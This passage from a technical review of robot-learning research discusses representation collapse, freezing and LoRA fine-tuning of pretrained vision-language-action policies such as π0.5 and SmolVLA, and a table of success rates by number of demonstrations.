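Their remedy first estimates which feature directions predict the action. It then trains the remaining directions to stay similar to those of a frozen image network and to spread over many dimensions. With π0.5 on LIBERO, this raised the effective rank of those directions from 7 to 78 (using a different formula from Kumar and colleagues'), but success rose only from 92.4% to 93.4%. The collapse had done little harm to the policy's performance on familiar tasks. Success rose more for OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, from 42.5% to 49.0%.

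When a real robot arm was tested with a block colour missing from the training data, the remedy raised successes from 15 to 20 out of 32 trials, which could be chance. Kachaev and colleagues kept OpenVLA's features close to those of a frozen image model and reported relative gains of up to 10% in changed scenes.

Other remedies limit how the pretrained weights change during training. *MAPS* (2025) describes methods that freeze the vision encoder and train a separate copy, or that blend the pretrained and adapted weights. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) protects the early layers while a vision-language model learns from robot data, and mixes in image captions so that the model continues to train on its original task. It then trains all the weights on the final task.

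### How much to freeze

Results on freezing pretrained weights in large robot models seem to conflict. Allshire and colleagues built a policy on Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and consistently found that freezing it worked poorly. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) froze the vision-language part of π0.5 and trained only its action expert, the part that produces movements. This policy succeeded in 130 of 200 trials.

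Pretraining on robot data is a likely reason for the difference. π0.5 had already been trained on data from many robots, so its frozen features were probably suited to control, while Gemma 3 had been trained on images and text. Allshire and colleagues also had 7,000 hours of demonstrations, so overfitting was much less of a concern.

Training too few weights can also fail. Cowling trained only small add-on matrices (a method called LoRA) in π0.5's action expert, which changed 0.07% of the model's weights, and the policy succeeded in 4 of 110 trials. In one test, a learning rate ten times higher raised successes from 0 to 5 in ten trials, so the low learning rate may have caused more of the failures than the small number of trained weights.

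The choice of features can matter even with a huge dataset. Allshire and colleagues compared two fine-tuned image encoders, CLIP and DINOv3, in otherwise identical policies. CLIP had learned to match images with captions, while DINOv3's features keep more detail about where things are. Average task progress was 58.8% with CLIP and 67.5% with DINOv3. DINOv3 did better at throwing bottles into a bin and turning mugs upright, but CLIP did better at loading a dish rack. Both encoders were pretrained, so the comparison does not show how a policy without a pretrained encoder would have done.

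### Where borrowed features pay

The trials in which Cowling's arm had to pick out a green ball offer the clearest comparison by number of demonstrations. The table shows successes out of 40 trials.

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | SmolVLA, among trials where the arm started |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 2 of 18 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 | 4 | 4 of 12 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 21 of 32 |
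| 100 | 37 | 30 | 14 | 14 of 23 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 | 15 | 15 of 21 |

ACT had no robot pretraining, but its image encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, so none of these policies learned visual features from the demonstrations alone. The table therefore shows how much robot pretraining and a much larger model together add to features learned from photographs.

π0.5's lead is too large to be chance at 12 and 25 demonstrations, and borderline at 50. ACT's lead at 100 and 200 could be chance. Training length also favoured ACT there, since it made about eight passes over the 200 demonstrations and π0.5 made two. The results show that π0.5's advantage disappeared under these training settings, but not that pretraining limited it.

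Pretraining mainly helped the arm find the ball. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5's gripper reached the ball in 27 of 40 trials, while ACT's reached it in 6 of 60. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball almost every time, and most of its remaining failures were in grasping. Simulated training had helped the chess robot in the same way.

SmolVLA was also pretrained on robot data, but with 12 demonstrations it did almost as badly as ACT, even in trials where the arm started moving. Pretraining on robot data therefore doesn't guarantee success with few demonstrations. π0.5 is larger than SmolVLA and was trained on far more robot data, but Cowling's results don't show which difference mattered.

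Kripner and Straka replaced π0.5's robot-trained weights with those of PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built on, and gave the action expert random weights. With 10,000 simulated demonstrations, this policy succeeded in 59.5% of trials, compared with 60.2% for the original π0.5. They did not repeat the test with 100 demonstrations, where robot pretraining would be more likely to help, or test a policy without the pretraining on images and text.

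For a robot that performs one task in a familiar scene, features learned from other data seem to help most when there are fewer than about 50 demonstrations. Pari and colleagues found a lower threshold. On two of their three tasks, learned features with a lookup gave clearly lower action error than fine-tuning the whole network only when there were fewer than 20 demonstrations. The threshold is probably higher when the robot will encounter new objects or rooms, because additional demonstrations from one familiar scene don't include them.

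DQfD usually has five episodes per game, well within the range where features learned from other data helped in robot tasks. But Atari screens look very different from photographs, and Hansen and colleagues suspect that a similar mismatch between real and simulated images held back their frozen encoders. Self-supervised training on game screens would avoid this mismatch. A randomly acting agent can easily supply any number of unlabelled screens, and Chen, Toyer and colleagues added data from random play to the pre-training data for three of their tasks. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, however, random play rarely gets past the first room, so only the human recordings would supply screens from later in the game.
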